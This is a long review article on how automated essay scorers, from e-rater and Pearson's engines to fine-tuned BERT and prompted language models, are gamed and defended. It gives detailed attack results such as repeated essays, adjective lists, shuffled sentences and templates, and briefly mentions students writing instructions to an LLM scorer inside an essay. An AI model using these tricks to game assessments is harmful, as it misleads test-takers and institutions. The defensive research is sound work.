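| Human rater finds it non-scorable | 0.47% | 0.04 |
| e-rater finds it is not English | 0.02% | 0.96 |
| e-rater finds it unlike the training essays | 0.95% | 2.65 |
| e-rater component is unreliable | 0.06% | 1.09 |

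Together the filters flagged about 1.5% of essays, or some 30,000. The most active filter mainly caught essays that humans could mark, and Yoon and colleagues say that ETS deliberately sets it to be cautious. The human rater had already removed most of the non-English text, so we can't tell from the tiny figure for it how common such text is or how well the automatic filters would work alone. Their performance alone matters most to programmes that have no human raters.

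e-rater's flags also differ in how well they predict disagreement with human raters. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some did so more consistently than others across four writing tasks. On three of the four tasks, e-rater had relatively little difficulty matching human marks in the first place.

### Off-topic essays on a new question

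The easiest way to recognise an off-topic essay is to compare it with other essays on the same question. Higgins, Burstein and Attali (2006), in *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data*, describe two such methods for Criterion, ETS's classroom writing service. The better one gives each essay an index based on its words:

index = (1/N) Σ √(S_i × (1 − G_i))

N is the number of words in the essay, S_i is how common word i is in essays on this question, and G_i is how common it is in essays on all questions. If the word "president" has an S of 0.6 and a G of 0.05, it contributes 0.75. The word "school", with the same S but a G of 0.5, contributes 0.55, because students mention school whatever the question. The method flags essays with a low index. It wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest essays and missed 28.2% of essays written for another question.

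Both methods need 200 to 300 human-marked essays per question. Criterion lets teachers write their own questions, for which no essays exist yet, so Higgins and colleagues developed a third method that compares the essay with the text of the question itself. It represents each text as a list of word weights and measures the angle between the two lists:

weight = (1 + log tf) × log(D / df)

similarity = (e · q) / (|e| × |q|)

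Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, D is the number of documents in a large general collection, and df is the number of those documents that contain the word. Rare words therefore get more weight. The vectors e and q hold the weights for the essay and the question. A similarity of 0 means the essay and question share no words apart from function words such as "the", which the method ignores.

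The memorised transport essay shows how this works. Suppose it has only six different content words, and compare it with its assigned question, "In the past, people were more friendly than they are today", and with another, "Governments should spend more on public transport than on roads". The counts are invented, and D is 1,000:

| Word | Uses in essay | df | Weight in essay | Weight in friendliness question | Weight in transport question |
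|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 4 | 500 | 1.7 | 0.7 | – |
| today | 1 | 250 | 1.4 | 1.4 | – |
| public | 3 | 200 | 3.4 | – | 1.6 |
| transport | 5 | 20 | 10.2 | – | 3.9 |
| roads | 2 | 20 | 6.6 | – | 3.9 |
| bus | 4 | 20 | 9.3 | – | – |
| past | 0 | 250 | – | 1.4 | – |
| friendly | 0 | 20 | – | 3.9 | – |
| governments | 0 | 100 | – | – | 2.3 |
| spend | 0 | 100 | – | – | 2.3 |

The similarity is 0.68 for the transport question and 0.04 for the friendliness question. A third question, "Schools should teach music", shares no words with the essay and gets 0.

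A similarity of 0.04 doesn't by itself show that an essay is off-topic. An honest student might write about polite neighbours and never use the word "friendly". Higgins and colleagues found that essays vary too much in their similarity to their own question for a fixed cut-off to work. Instead, they rank the questions by their similarity to the essay and accept the essay if its assigned question is among the top N. The transport essay's assigned question comes second, so the method flags the essay if N is 1 and accepts it if N is 2. If the transport question isn't on the list, the essay passes even when N is 1, because 0.04 is then the highest similarity.

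Higgins and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 school essays and 36 questions. For new questions, they preferred to flag an essay as off-topic if its assigned question ranked outside about the top 10 of 35 in similarity to the essay. This wrongly flagged 6.8% of honest essays and missed 22.9% of off-topic ones. Chance explains much of the miss rate. The question that an off-topic essay really answered wasn't on the list, so the assigned question had no particular reason to rank high or low, and a random ranking would put it in the top ten 29% of the time. A longer list with the same cutoff would catch more off-topic essays but also wrongly flag more honest ones.

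Louis and Higgins (2010), in *Off-topic essay detection using short prompt texts*, used nine other questions and required the assigned one to rank first. Random ranking would then miss 10% of off-topic essays, which is close to what they found:

| Writers | Average content words in question | Honest essays flagged | Off-topic essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 276 | 0.7% | 11.8% |
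| Graduate school applicants | 60 | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Graduate school applicants | 13 | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| English learners | 9 | 9.7% | 11.1% |

Short questions cause false flags because they give an essay few words to match, and learners may misspell those few. Louis and Higgins therefore correct misspellings of the question's words and add related words to the question. For "friendly", they add other forms such as "friendlier", synonyms, words used in similar contexts such as "polite", and words people associate with it such as "smile". They count each original word twenty times and each added word once, so a few bad additions do little harm. Spelling correction and the best additions together cut false flags from 9.7% to 4.7% for learners and from 2.9% to 1.5% for applicants, and hardly changed the share of off-topic essays missed.

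These tests take honest essays written for one question and treat them as off-topic essays for another. According to Higgins and colleagues, the most common off-topic essays in practice are irrelevant musings by bored or hostile students. In one such essay, a student called Maria addresses the computer, explains that her school doesn't require this part of the test, and apologises for her laziness.

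Similarity to the question alone is a poor guide to bad-faith essays, because musings have too little of it and copied questions have too much, with honest essays in between. Higgins and colleagues therefore combine it with the number of content words, the share of them absent from the question, the variety of vocabulary, and the frequency of words like "hello" and "thanks" that suggest the student is addressing someone. A support vector machine, which can learn a curved boundary between two groups, classifies essays from these features. It missed 12.7% of bad-faith essays from the GMAT business school test, 30% from the GRE and 36.8% from TOEFL, with false flag rates of 0.9%, 0.9% and 5.9%, respectively.

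The real error rates could be higher. All the bad-faith essays came from tests for adults and all the honest ones from students in grades 6 to 12, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell adults' writing from students'. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but assume that off-topic essays differ from honest ones in much the same way at any age.

An essay has to pass both the bad-faith check and the ranking, so the combined false-flag rate is between 6.8% and 9.6%, depending on how many essays both checks wrongly flag. That rate is high for a classroom with few off-topic essays. Higgins and colleagues suggest a milder response than rejection, such as asking students to confirm that they submitted the right essay.

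Some current software still checks essays for words from the topic. Vantage's *Types of Flagged Essays in the Portfolio with Samples and Solutions* (2026) explains that MY Access flags an essay as off-topic if it contains too few relevant keywords. A student could presumably get a memorised essay past a check like this by including enough of the question's vocabulary.

### The e-rater advisory against BABEL

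None of e-rater's existing flags, which ETS calls advisories, caught BABEL essays. Cahill and colleagues generated more than a thousand BABEL essays for each of 100 questions from three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence, grammaticality and the use of sources, lowered many of these scores to 3 but still scored the essays far too high.

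The researchers built a detector from the features that e-rater already computes. For comparison, they chose about 97,000 genuine essays with a similar distribution of e-rater marks, so that the detector couldn't identify BABEL essays simply by their high marks. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the data. It classified all of the remaining 41,260 essays correctly.

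The individual features explain why this was so easy. Cahill and colleagues compared BABEL and honest essays on each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that lie below the same feature value. It is 0 if the groups have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

| Feature | Lowest of five tasks | Highest of five tasks |
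|---|---|---|
| Rarity of vocabulary | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grammaticality, based on word sequences | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Word length | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Discourse coherence | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Spelling and other mechanics | 0.21 | 0.37 |

A single vocabulary cut-off for each task would have separated almost all the essays. The detector therefore recognises BABEL's peculiar vocabulary very well, but its perfect score is no evidence that it could recognise nonsense made of ordinary words. Cahill and colleagues note that essays that are only partly nonsense would be harder to detect. Perelman objects to the advisory because BABEL was only meant to demonstrate a weakness that students could exploit in other ways.

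The false flag rate is more impressive. The advisory flagged 90 of 434,656 real test essays, or about one in 4,800. (The abstract gives 76, which is the figure for one of the five tasks.) Human raters had found 58 of the 90 non-scorable or given them zero, and had given 31 a 1 and one a 2, so at worst the detector sends a few very weak essays to a human.

One flagged essay summarises a text about an invasive flatworm. It uses "perusing" instead of "reading" and says the worm lacks "characteristic predators", presumably meaning natural ones. This looks like a memorised answer in which someone replaced words with synonyms, although Cahill and colleagues don't suggest that. If so, the detector caught a realistic attack despite being trained on an unrealistic one.

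The researchers also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between every pair of content words in an essay. On an opinion task, the average was 0.093 for BABEL essays and 0.132 for honest ones, and the two groups' scores barely overlapped. On a task that asked for a summary of two sources, honest essays averaged only 0.103, and many scored in the same range as BABEL essays. Because the measure includes every pair of words regardless of position, shuffling an essay's sentences would not change it.

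Cahill and colleagues wrote in 2018 that ETS was adding the detector to e-rater. On high-stakes tests, flagged essays would go to a human rater, while a practice service with no human raters could give them a zero. ETS received a patent in December 2023 that names Cahill and colleagues as inventors.

### Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor

Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor checks whether it can mark an essay reliably before scoring it. In *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process*, Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues (2012) explain that it typically sends essays to a human if they appear to be off-topic, not in English, or "highly unusual or creative". Customers can add their own criteria. Cahill and colleagues report that a 2013 study of gaming by Lochbaum and others at Pearson describes a mixture of rules and statistical outlier checks, which Pearson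 can make stricter for high-stakes tests.

Foltz, Rosenstein and Lochbaum (2013), in *Improving performance of automated scoring through detection of outliers*, discuss one such test, the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an essay's features x are from the average μ of the training essays, allowing for how the features normally vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair is related. If the features are essay length and the number of different words, with a correlation of 0.9, an essay 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 2.4. An essay 1.5 standard deviations above average in length but 1.5 below in different words has a D² of 45, although neither value is unusual alone. If the features are normally distributed, only 5% of essays would have a D² above 6. The second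 essay might repeat the same paragraph, a trick that once fooled e-rater.

Essay features often aren't normally distributed. On 559 essays, Foltz and colleagues found that measures of coherence and of word sequences had long tails, so extreme values were more common than a normal distribution predicts. A cut-off based on that distribution would therefore flag many essays that the scorer could have marked accurately. Setting a better cut-off requires more training essays.

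They also show why a scorer needs such checks. One of their coherence features measures the similarity between neighbouring sentences. Human marks rose with similarity and then fell, since sentences can be too repetitive as well as too disconnected. A straight line fitted to the data slopes downwards, so a linear scorer that relied on this feature would give the most credit to the least coherent essays. Pearson's scorer does not use all the features in the study.

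The best public test of Pearson's checks uses about 24,000 answers to two questions from the 2011 Texas state writing test. Human raters and the machine marked every essay from 1 to 4, including the ones that the machine flagged:

| | Question 1, flagged | Question 1, others | Question 2, flagged | Question 2, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays flagged | 717 | – | 630 | – |
| Same mark as humans | 53.0% | 55.2% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
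| Within one mark | 96.9% | 97.9% | 96.2% | 98.6% |

Foltz and colleagues conclude from the two-point difference in exact agreement that the checks are effective, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Errors of more than one mark are better evidence, at least on the second question, where they were almost three times as common among flagged essays. But there were only about 46 such errors among the 1,347 flagged essays, compared with roughly 400 among the unflagged essays if the two questions had similar numbers of answers. On that assumption, sending every flagged essay to a human would have corrected about a tenth of the large errors.

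Many of the flagged essays were also good. Human raters gave the top mark to 133 of the 717 on the first question.

ETS's speech scorer has a filter that looks for signs of faulty speech recognition, and it tends to flag answers that the machine scores less accurately. Yoon and colleagues found that, among answers humans could mark, human and machine marks differed by an average of 0.83 for flagged answers and 0.48 for the rest, on a scale from 1 to 4. The filter flagged about 4% of these answers. On the low-stakes practice test for which ETS built it, flagged answers got no mark.

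### Memorised templates

Many candidates for the Pearson Test of English memorise templates that cover most of an essay. A typical one begins with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes a series of changes to Pearson's scoring that began with automated detection.

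*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* describes Pearson's template detector. The detector divides known templates into short pieces because candidates mix parts of several. It then searches the answer for passages that match a piece or the question, allowing approximate matches so that a misspelled word doesn't hide a template. Finally, it counts the words that match neither. If a 250-word answer has 180 words from templates and 30 from the question, the remaining 40 words, or 16%, are the candidate's own. A random forest uses these counts and percentages to decide whether the answer relies heavily on templates.

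Pearson chose this design over a fine-tuned transformer, which might have memorised the templates in the training data. Its staff can add new templates to the list without retraining anything. They tested the detector on 106 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of templates | 32 | 23 |
| Little or no use | 0 | 51 |

Pearson deliberately sets the threshold to avoid false flags, so the detector misses 42% of heavily templated answers. Some of the missed answers used templates that weren't on the list. The detector raised no false flags, but with only 51 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Pearson has people check a sample of flagged answers before it settles on a threshold.

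Human raters also struggle to recognise templates. Two raters who each read 4,000 answers for another labelling project agreed only 77% of the time on whether an answer was templated. Raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt until they see nearly the same words in several answers. A programme that relies on one human reading to catch gaming, as in the route through e-rater, could therefore easily miss a good template.

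### What the companies publish

ETS and Pearson disclose more about which problems they screen for than about how well the screens work. In *e-rater Scoring Engine*, ETS tells customers that the program flags off-topic or inconsistent answers for review. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside ETS could reproduce their exact results, because the data and the software that computes the features are proprietary. Pearson publishes a chart of how often its template detector flags answers over several months, but redacts the percentages and dates. It also doesn't describe how it discovers new templates.

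The available figures mostly count flagged essays. Yoon and colleagues' 1.5% helps estimate how many extra human readings a programme needs, but not how many gamed essays passed every filter. To estimate that, a company would need experts to check a random sample of unflagged essays for gaming, preferably with many essays side by side so they could spot repeated templates.

Companies now also need to screen for essays written by AI. ETS's *AI assisted writing implications for automated scoring* reports that e-rater gives such essays higher marks than human raters do, and recommends adding a check for them on tests where AI is not allowed. Detectors for AI-written essays are trained on examples of AI writing, but students may use a different model from the ones that produced those examples, as Zu, Fauss and Li point out in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a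 Writing Test* (2025).

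## The case that large language model scorers need fewer added defenses

All of these defenses make up for a scorer that can't recognise nonsense by itself. Another view is that this weakness was specific to small models trained on a few thousand essays. A scorer trained on the roughly 1,800 marked answers to one ASAP question learns what separates good answers from bad ones in that set, which contains no gibberish. A large language model has already learned from a wide range of text how sentences follow one another and what an answer to a question looks like. Given the marking scheme, it should give nonsense a low mark without being trained to.

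BERT complicates this argument because it too had general pretraining, yet Singla and colleagues' BERT scorer largely ignored word order. Perhaps newer models have learned far more about language than BERT did. Or perhaps the problem is fine-tuning on human marks, which can teach any model shortcuts such as rewarding length, and which a model that works only from a prompt avoids. Which explanation is right matters to a testing company, which would rather fine-tune because prompted models usually agree less well with human raters.

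### A scorer for situational judgment

The most favourable evidence comes from a situational judgment test, which describes a difficult situation and asks what the people in it should do. The test measures skills such as collaboration, not writing, and the answers average 54 words.

In March 2026, two researchers at the company that runs the test reported how its scorer responds to altered answers. Large language models from the GPT-5 series extract features related to the skill being tested from each answer. A conventional regression then weights those features to calculate the mark, so the language models never assign it directly.

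Judging by their counts and percentages, the researchers had about 545 answers. They give effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two average marks divided by the marks' standard deviation. Reading level here is a US school grade calculated from word and sentence length.

| Change to the answers | Average mark | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None (reading level 10.5) | 3.11 | – |
| Simplified to reading level 3.2 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
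| Simplified to reading level 4.7 | 3.00 | −0.09 |
| Made more complex, to reading level 13.2 | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Spelling errors made no meaningful difference until about a third of the characters were wrong. Padding an answer didn't help, and duplicating large passages lowered the mark on average, although repeating paragraphs was once one of the best ways to fool e-rater. The researchers conclude that scorers built on language models can be robust if developers design them around the skill that the test measures. They warn that less capable models may not do as well.

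Some of these results would be a problem for an essay test. One answer kept its mark of 4.6 after the researchers rewrote it from an eleventh-grade reading level to a second-grade one. That is right for a test of collaboration, but a writing test is supposed to reward vocabulary and sentence structure. The padding also only named the skill that the question assessed or restated the scenario. It was uninformative but not gibberish, so the padding tests provide little evidence about BABEL essays.

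The off-topic results matter more. The scorer heavily penalised answers to the wrong question, without a separate check for relevance. But only 35% of answers paired with a question on a different skill got the lowest mark, as did only 13% of those paired with another question on the same skill. The same-skill answers, which lost 0.73 points on average, resemble a real form of gaming, in which a candidate memorises one polished story about teamwork and tells it whatever the question. The researchers still recommend flagging unusual answers, and they suggest more work on memorised phrases, of which they tested only one.

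### Shuffled sentences

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, compared the two kinds of scorer directly. They fine-tuned BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on 9,900 essays from the TOEFL test, and they prompted GPT and Llama models to mark essays without training. Then they altered 1,100 other TOEFL essays in eight ways. These are the average changes in the mark for three of them, on a scale from 1 to 5:

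| Scorer | Sentences shuffled | Words swapped within half the sentences | More elaborate wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | −0.01 | −1.26 | +0.42 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | −0.02 | −1.13 | +0.24 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | −0.06 | −1.24 | +0.33 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | −0.42 | −0.59 | +0.27 |
| GPT-4, prompted | −0.29 | −0.80 | +0.66 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), prompted | −0.23 | −0.17 | +0.57 |
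| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), prompted | −0.19 | −0.41 | +1.19 |

The prompted models clearly respond more to shuffled sentences, but still only slightly. The largest drop, 0.42, is about a tenth of the marking range, far less than people in Kabra and colleagues' experiment typically took off an altered essay. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 explain its marks, and annotators who compared its comments on an original essay and on a fully shuffled copy could tell only 20% of the time that something had changed.

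Larger models weren't safer either. The larger Llama reacted slightly less to shuffling than the smaller one, and GPT-4 reacted less than GPT-3.5. The larger Llama also raised its scores by far the most for elaborate wording. In Wang and colleagues' example, a learner's plan to open a shoe shop becomes "my ambition is to accumulate sufficient capital". Marking schemes for English tests reward a wide vocabulary, so some increase is correct, but an increase of more than a point out of five gives coaching firms a reason to teach elaborate wording.

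The same experiments help separate the two explanations for BERT's weakness. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on between 50 and 800 essays by English learners in American schools. Its agreement with human raters rose to roughly BERT's level, and most versions, though not the one trained on 200 essays, still lowered the mark for shuffled sentences about as much as the prompted model did. This suggests that what a model learned before fine-tuning matters more than the fine-tuning itself, at least with a few hundred essays. BERT and its relatives were trained on thousands, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on that many might have given it the same weakness.

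### Repeated essays

Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, give the clearest example of a bad habit. Both work at ETS. Their "LLM" is DeBERTa, which is much closer to BERT than to the models that people now chat with, and they fine-tuned it on 15,528 essays from PERSUADE 2.0. It marked the 10,356 test essays very accurately, with a QWK of 0.87. They then altered the test essays and recorded the average change on a scale from 1 to 6:

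| Change to the essay | Average change in mark |
|---|---|
| All words scrambled | −2.10 |
| Blocks of text between line breaks scrambled | −0.06 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
| Three impressive but empty sentences added | −0.05 |
| Whole essay repeated once | +0.93 |
| Whole essay repeated twice | +1.28 |

Nearly 80% of the essays gained at least one point when their text appeared twice in a row. Essays that deserved a 3 gained the most, about a point and a half when their text appeared three times, enough to turn a weak essay into a good one.

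This scorer had several times as many training essays as any ASAP scorer, so a shortage of essays can't be the whole explanation. Human raters usually give longer essays higher marks, and ordinary training essays don't contain the same text two or three times. More essays of the same kind would still train the scorer to associate length with higher marks. A few lines of code can detect a repeated essay, as Ravindran and Choi point out, but the scorer did need that added check.

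The failed attacks are weak evidence that DeBERTa has no triggers. Ravindran and Choi compared how often each word occurred in high-scoring and low-scoring essays, then drew ten words at random from the top 100. Unlike Singla and colleagues, who searched for triggers, they didn't test which words this scorer responds to.

### Lists of adjectives

Prompted models seem to have the opposite problem with length. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) prompted six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini, to mark ordinary essays. Compared with human raters, the models gave higher marks to short, undeveloped essays and lower marks to well-developed ones with minor errors. They often gave short essays credit for addressing the question. Agreement with human raters was poor. On two ASAP questions, every model had a QWK below 0.30, compared with 0.72 between the two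 human raters. Mathew and colleagues didn't test any attacks, but the pattern suggests that students could game these models by writing very little.

*Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) had already found that this can work. The team used the marking scheme of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which gives up to 200 points for each of five skills. They compared a fine-tuned BERT, a fine-tuned Phi-3 with 14 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they prompted without fine-tuning.

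Their imaginary attackers are students who see nothing but their marks and share tips with each other. To guess what such students would work out, the researchers fitted a linear regression to 72 simple features of marked essays. It gave the most weight to features like the share of adverbs and adjectives, so they wrote nine texts stuffed with adverbs, adjectives or both, and later a tenth. Here are the marks out of 1,000 for six of the ten, all of which deserve zero or close to it:

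| Text | BERT | Phi-3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of ten adverbs | 360 | 80 | 560 |
| List of twelve adjectives | 360 | 240 | 640 |
| The adjective list in each of four paragraphs | 440 | 440 | 400 |
| One sentence full of adjectives, 40 times | 640 | 240 | 0 |
| One sentence full of adverbs and adjectives, 40 times | 680 | 240 | 40 |
| A generic conclusion, in seven identical paragraphs | 800 | 560 | 160 |

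Brazilian schools usually require 60% or 70% to pass, so Silveira and colleagues set the pass mark at 600. BERT passed four of the ten texts, Gemini one and Phi-3 none. The larger models did better, which fits the argument, but 560 is still far too high for a pasted conclusion that would suit almost any essay.

Repetition raises BERT's marks but lowers Gemini's, so a list is more likely to pass Gemini if it appears only once. Similarly, Gemini gave the generic conclusion 160 when it was repeated and 440 when the researchers submitted a single paragraph of it. A minimum length, which operational systems already enforce, would have blocked the list that passed. Gemini therefore needed only one simple addition on these ten texts, which supports the claim that such scorers need fewer defenses, but not that they need none. However, the researchers tested only one text per attack, and both Gemini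 1.5 Flash and Phi-3 are well behind current models.

Language models can also give too much credit for very little text when they grade short answers. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) prompted the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to mark science answers against a reference answer. It frequently labelled irrelevant answers "partially correct". When the researchers replaced students' answers with the single word "solution", the model sometimes filled in the missing reasoning from the reference answer. A scorer trained only on marks couldn't make this mistake, because it doesn't generate reasoning. A model's ability to infer what people mean may make it too generous to meaningless answers.

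### What a fixed list of attacks can show

Whether these studies show that large language model scorers need fewer added defenses depends on how the researchers chose their attacks. The situational judgment study, Wang and colleagues, and Ravindran and Choi each applied a preset list of alterations and averaged the results. Robustness to such a list is evidence only about the attacks on it and very similar ones. It is not evidence about attacks in general, because students keep the tricks that work rather than picking them at random.

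Of the four groups, only Silveira and colleagues used their results to design another attack. After the first nine attacks, Phi-3 looked a good deal safer than it was. It had given an average mark of 280 and a highest mark of 440, and it had given every text zero for the fifth skill, which concerns the essay's conclusion. The researchers wrote the generic conclusion to target those zeros, and Phi-3's mark jumped to 560. Only 40 of those points were for the conclusion, and the rest came from the other four skills, so the attack worked partly for reasons the researchers hadn't planned. This was a single attempt, made without access to the model's weights.

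Averages can also hide successful gaming. Duplicating passages lowered marks on average in the situational judgment test, but some answers may still have gained from it, and a coaching firm would look for those. Researchers could report the share of answers that gained and the largest gain, as Ravindran and Choi partly do for repeated essays. They could also let someone with access to the marks search for failures in a set number of attempts. If a scorer held up against a few thousand of these guided attempts, the case for dropping other defenses would be much stronger than if it held up against ten alterations chosen in advance.

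New kinds of scorer can also be gamed in new ways. If the scorer is a model that takes instructions, a student can write instructions to it in the essay. Deng and colleagues found that Qwen rejected over 90% of answers that did this or were otherwise empty, but some of the rest earned credit.

### Whether the marking scheme controls the mark

Part of the appeal of a large language model is that its prompt can include the marking scheme. If the scheme mentions cohesion, the model should score cohesion, and an essay with good vocabulary but no connected thought should lose marks for incoherence without gaining too many for vocabulary. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) tested whether models have anything like separate controls for each criterion. The study prompted 25 base models from 14 families, with between 0.13 and 10.31 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. Base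 models have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions.

They took 26 good answers from an English test for Taiwanese students and had another language model spoil each one on a single criterion at a time, such as grammar, vocabulary or cohesion. Two trained raters confirmed that the intended criterion had suffered. For each criterion r, the researchers then compared the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes while reading, for the good and the spoiled versions:

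v_r = average activation for good answers − average activation for spoiled answers

They scaled v_r to length 1. It points in the direction of "better on this criterion" inside the model. Next, they gave the model a spoiled answer and pushed its activations h in that direction:

h′ = h + α × L × v_r

L is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, and α, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.5, sets the strength of the push. They then measured the change in the expected mark, which is the average of the possible marks weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

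If the controls were separate, pushing towards "better grammar" should raise the mark of an answer with spoiled grammar more than pushing towards "better vocabulary" does. But the matching push beat a mismatched one by only 0.0074 points on average, less than 2% of the effect of the push itself. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect, and the direction for the relevance of an argument had no detectable effect on the mark.

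The models did contain better information than they used. Huang and colleagues ran a simple regression on the activations, which in the best layer explained about 77% of the variance in human marks for the longest task. But across all three tasks, this information typically faded by about a third before the final layer, where the model produces its mark. So the claim that a broadly trained model can recognise a good essay may well be true even if its marks don't reflect this.

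Huang and colleagues did not test gaming attacks, and the marks from their small, untuned models correlate only modestly with human ones. Human raters also let an overall impression influence their marks for separate criteria (the halo effect), so the models may partly be copying people. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that asking a language model for several marks at once will remove the need for a separate detector. Farag and colleagues' joint system catches shuffled essays because its two branches score them differently. If a language model's marks for cohesion and vocabulary rise and fall together, there will be little difference to detect.

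Evidence from essays at three British universities also suggests that surface features strongly influence machine marks. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) measured 33 features, such as word count, readability and errors. At Manchester Metropolitan, 29 of them correlated more strongly with machine marks than with human marks, as did 27 at Cambridge but only 14 at Nottingham. These correlations don't show that a student could raise a mark by changing a feature, but they suggest which features a student might try changing first.

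### Results that expire

A fine-tuned BERT stays the same until its owner changes it, but many of the strongest language models run on someone else's servers, and the provider can replace or withdraw them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian essays and 11 of them also mark 1,400 ASAP essays. All five model version changes in the study shifted how severely the model marked, by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and a provider withdrew one model partway through the study.

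These were honest essays, so the shifts don't show that any model became easier to fool. But a company that relies on a model's own resistance to nonsense has to test that resistance again after every update. Sunkavalli found that re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. A company could keep a similar set of gamed essays and run it whenever the model changes, adding new tricks as people discover them. Sunkavalli also found that scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved halo. Both measures are cheaper than training a second network, but a company would still have to add them.

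## The case that defenses cannot replace a human reader

Critics of machine marking reject the assumption, shared by all the positions so far, that a machine's marks become trustworthy once the scorer is good enough or has the right checks. They argue that people write essays so that someone will understand them, and that a program which doesn't understand an essay can't judge it, with or without a detector. Perelman makes this case in the most detail, first in a 2017 report against machine marking of Australia's national writing test and then in his 2020 article on BABEL and e-rater.

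### One correlate after another

Scorers measure features that tend to accompany good writing. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (Perelman, 2017) explains that they measure how well a paragraph develops its topic by counting its sentences, and that counting commas has helped them match human marks. A student who wants a higher mark can add sentences and commas without otherwise improving the essay.

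A defense adds another measurement. Suppose that a scorer computes features f(x) of an essay x and converts them into a mark F, while a detector computes a suspicion score g(x) and sends the essay to a person if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Then

mark(x) = F(f(x)) whenever g(x) ≤ τ

Two unflagged essays with the same features get the same mark, even if one makes a good argument and the other makes none. The detector only changes what a gamed essay has to look like. A coach can get past a perplexity detector with empty sentences made of common phrases, and past a detector of known templates with a new template. Another detector would only add another condition of this kind, so sceptics conclude that only a reader who responds to meaning can end the cycle of new detectors and new ways around them.

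This shows that undeserving essays with the right features exist, but not that a student can write one in half an hour. If meeting all the conditions takes as much skill as writing a decent essay, gaming the scorer is pointless. Perelman mentions an ETS experiment in which replacing 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones raised marks only modestly, and objects that 5% is just ten words in a 200-word essay. The objection is fair, but an essay with many more replacements would start to read like BABEL's output and be easier to detect.

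The premise that machines can only count also fits e-rater much better than a large language model, which can summarise an essay's argument and point out its flaws. Perelman wrote before such scorers existed and limited his conclusion to computers with "their current limitations". A sceptic today could still argue that a model's marks may not depend on this ability. Huang and colleagues give this some support, because their small models contained better information about essays than the marks reflected.

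### What the BABEL advisory leaves in place

Perelman calls ETS's BABEL advisory "a solution in search of a problem", since no student could use the generator in an exam. All four scoring engines his team could access gave BABEL essays high marks. Pearson refused to let him test its engine, saying he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

The advisory flags the generator's output, but it doesn't make e-rater any better at detecting nonsense. Perelman notes that the newer e-rater still gave BABEL essays almost entirely 5s on a task that asks English learners to compare two sources. He predicts that the advisory will miss students who pad their essays and memorise long words, including pairs like "undoubtedly and indubitably". He didn't test this, but it is plausible, because a student with a few dozen memorised words would probably use much less extreme vocabulary than BABEL does.

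Perelman's BABEL essays got their top marks from a practice service with no human raters, so those marks don't show how the essays would score on the real GRE, where a person reads every essay.

### The NAPLAN dispute

NAPLAN tests Australian students in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9, and its markers score writing on ten criteria, including audience and ideas. *NAPLAN authority finds software can mark exams as well as teachers* (iTnews) reports that ACARA, which runs the test, tried four commercial scorers and said that the differences between human and machine marks were "not statistically significant". ACARA planned for both a person and a computer to mark every essay in 2018, and for people to check any writing that the computer could not recognise (ABC News, 2020). The teachers' union IEU reports that ACARA aimed for full automation by 2020.

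Perelman objects that the test set contained only 339 essays, all on one persuasive question. An even split would give about 85 per year group (he says about 110, which appears to be a slip). A difference that isn't statistically significant in so small a sample may still be large enough to matter.

He also asks whether scoring would be harder if the machines had to mark younger and older students separately. This could make a big difference, because pooling groups with different average marks inflates QWK, as it does across the ASAP questions. If the average marks in the four year groups were 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, a program that simply gave each student the average mark for their year would get a QWK of about 0.71 on the pooled essays.

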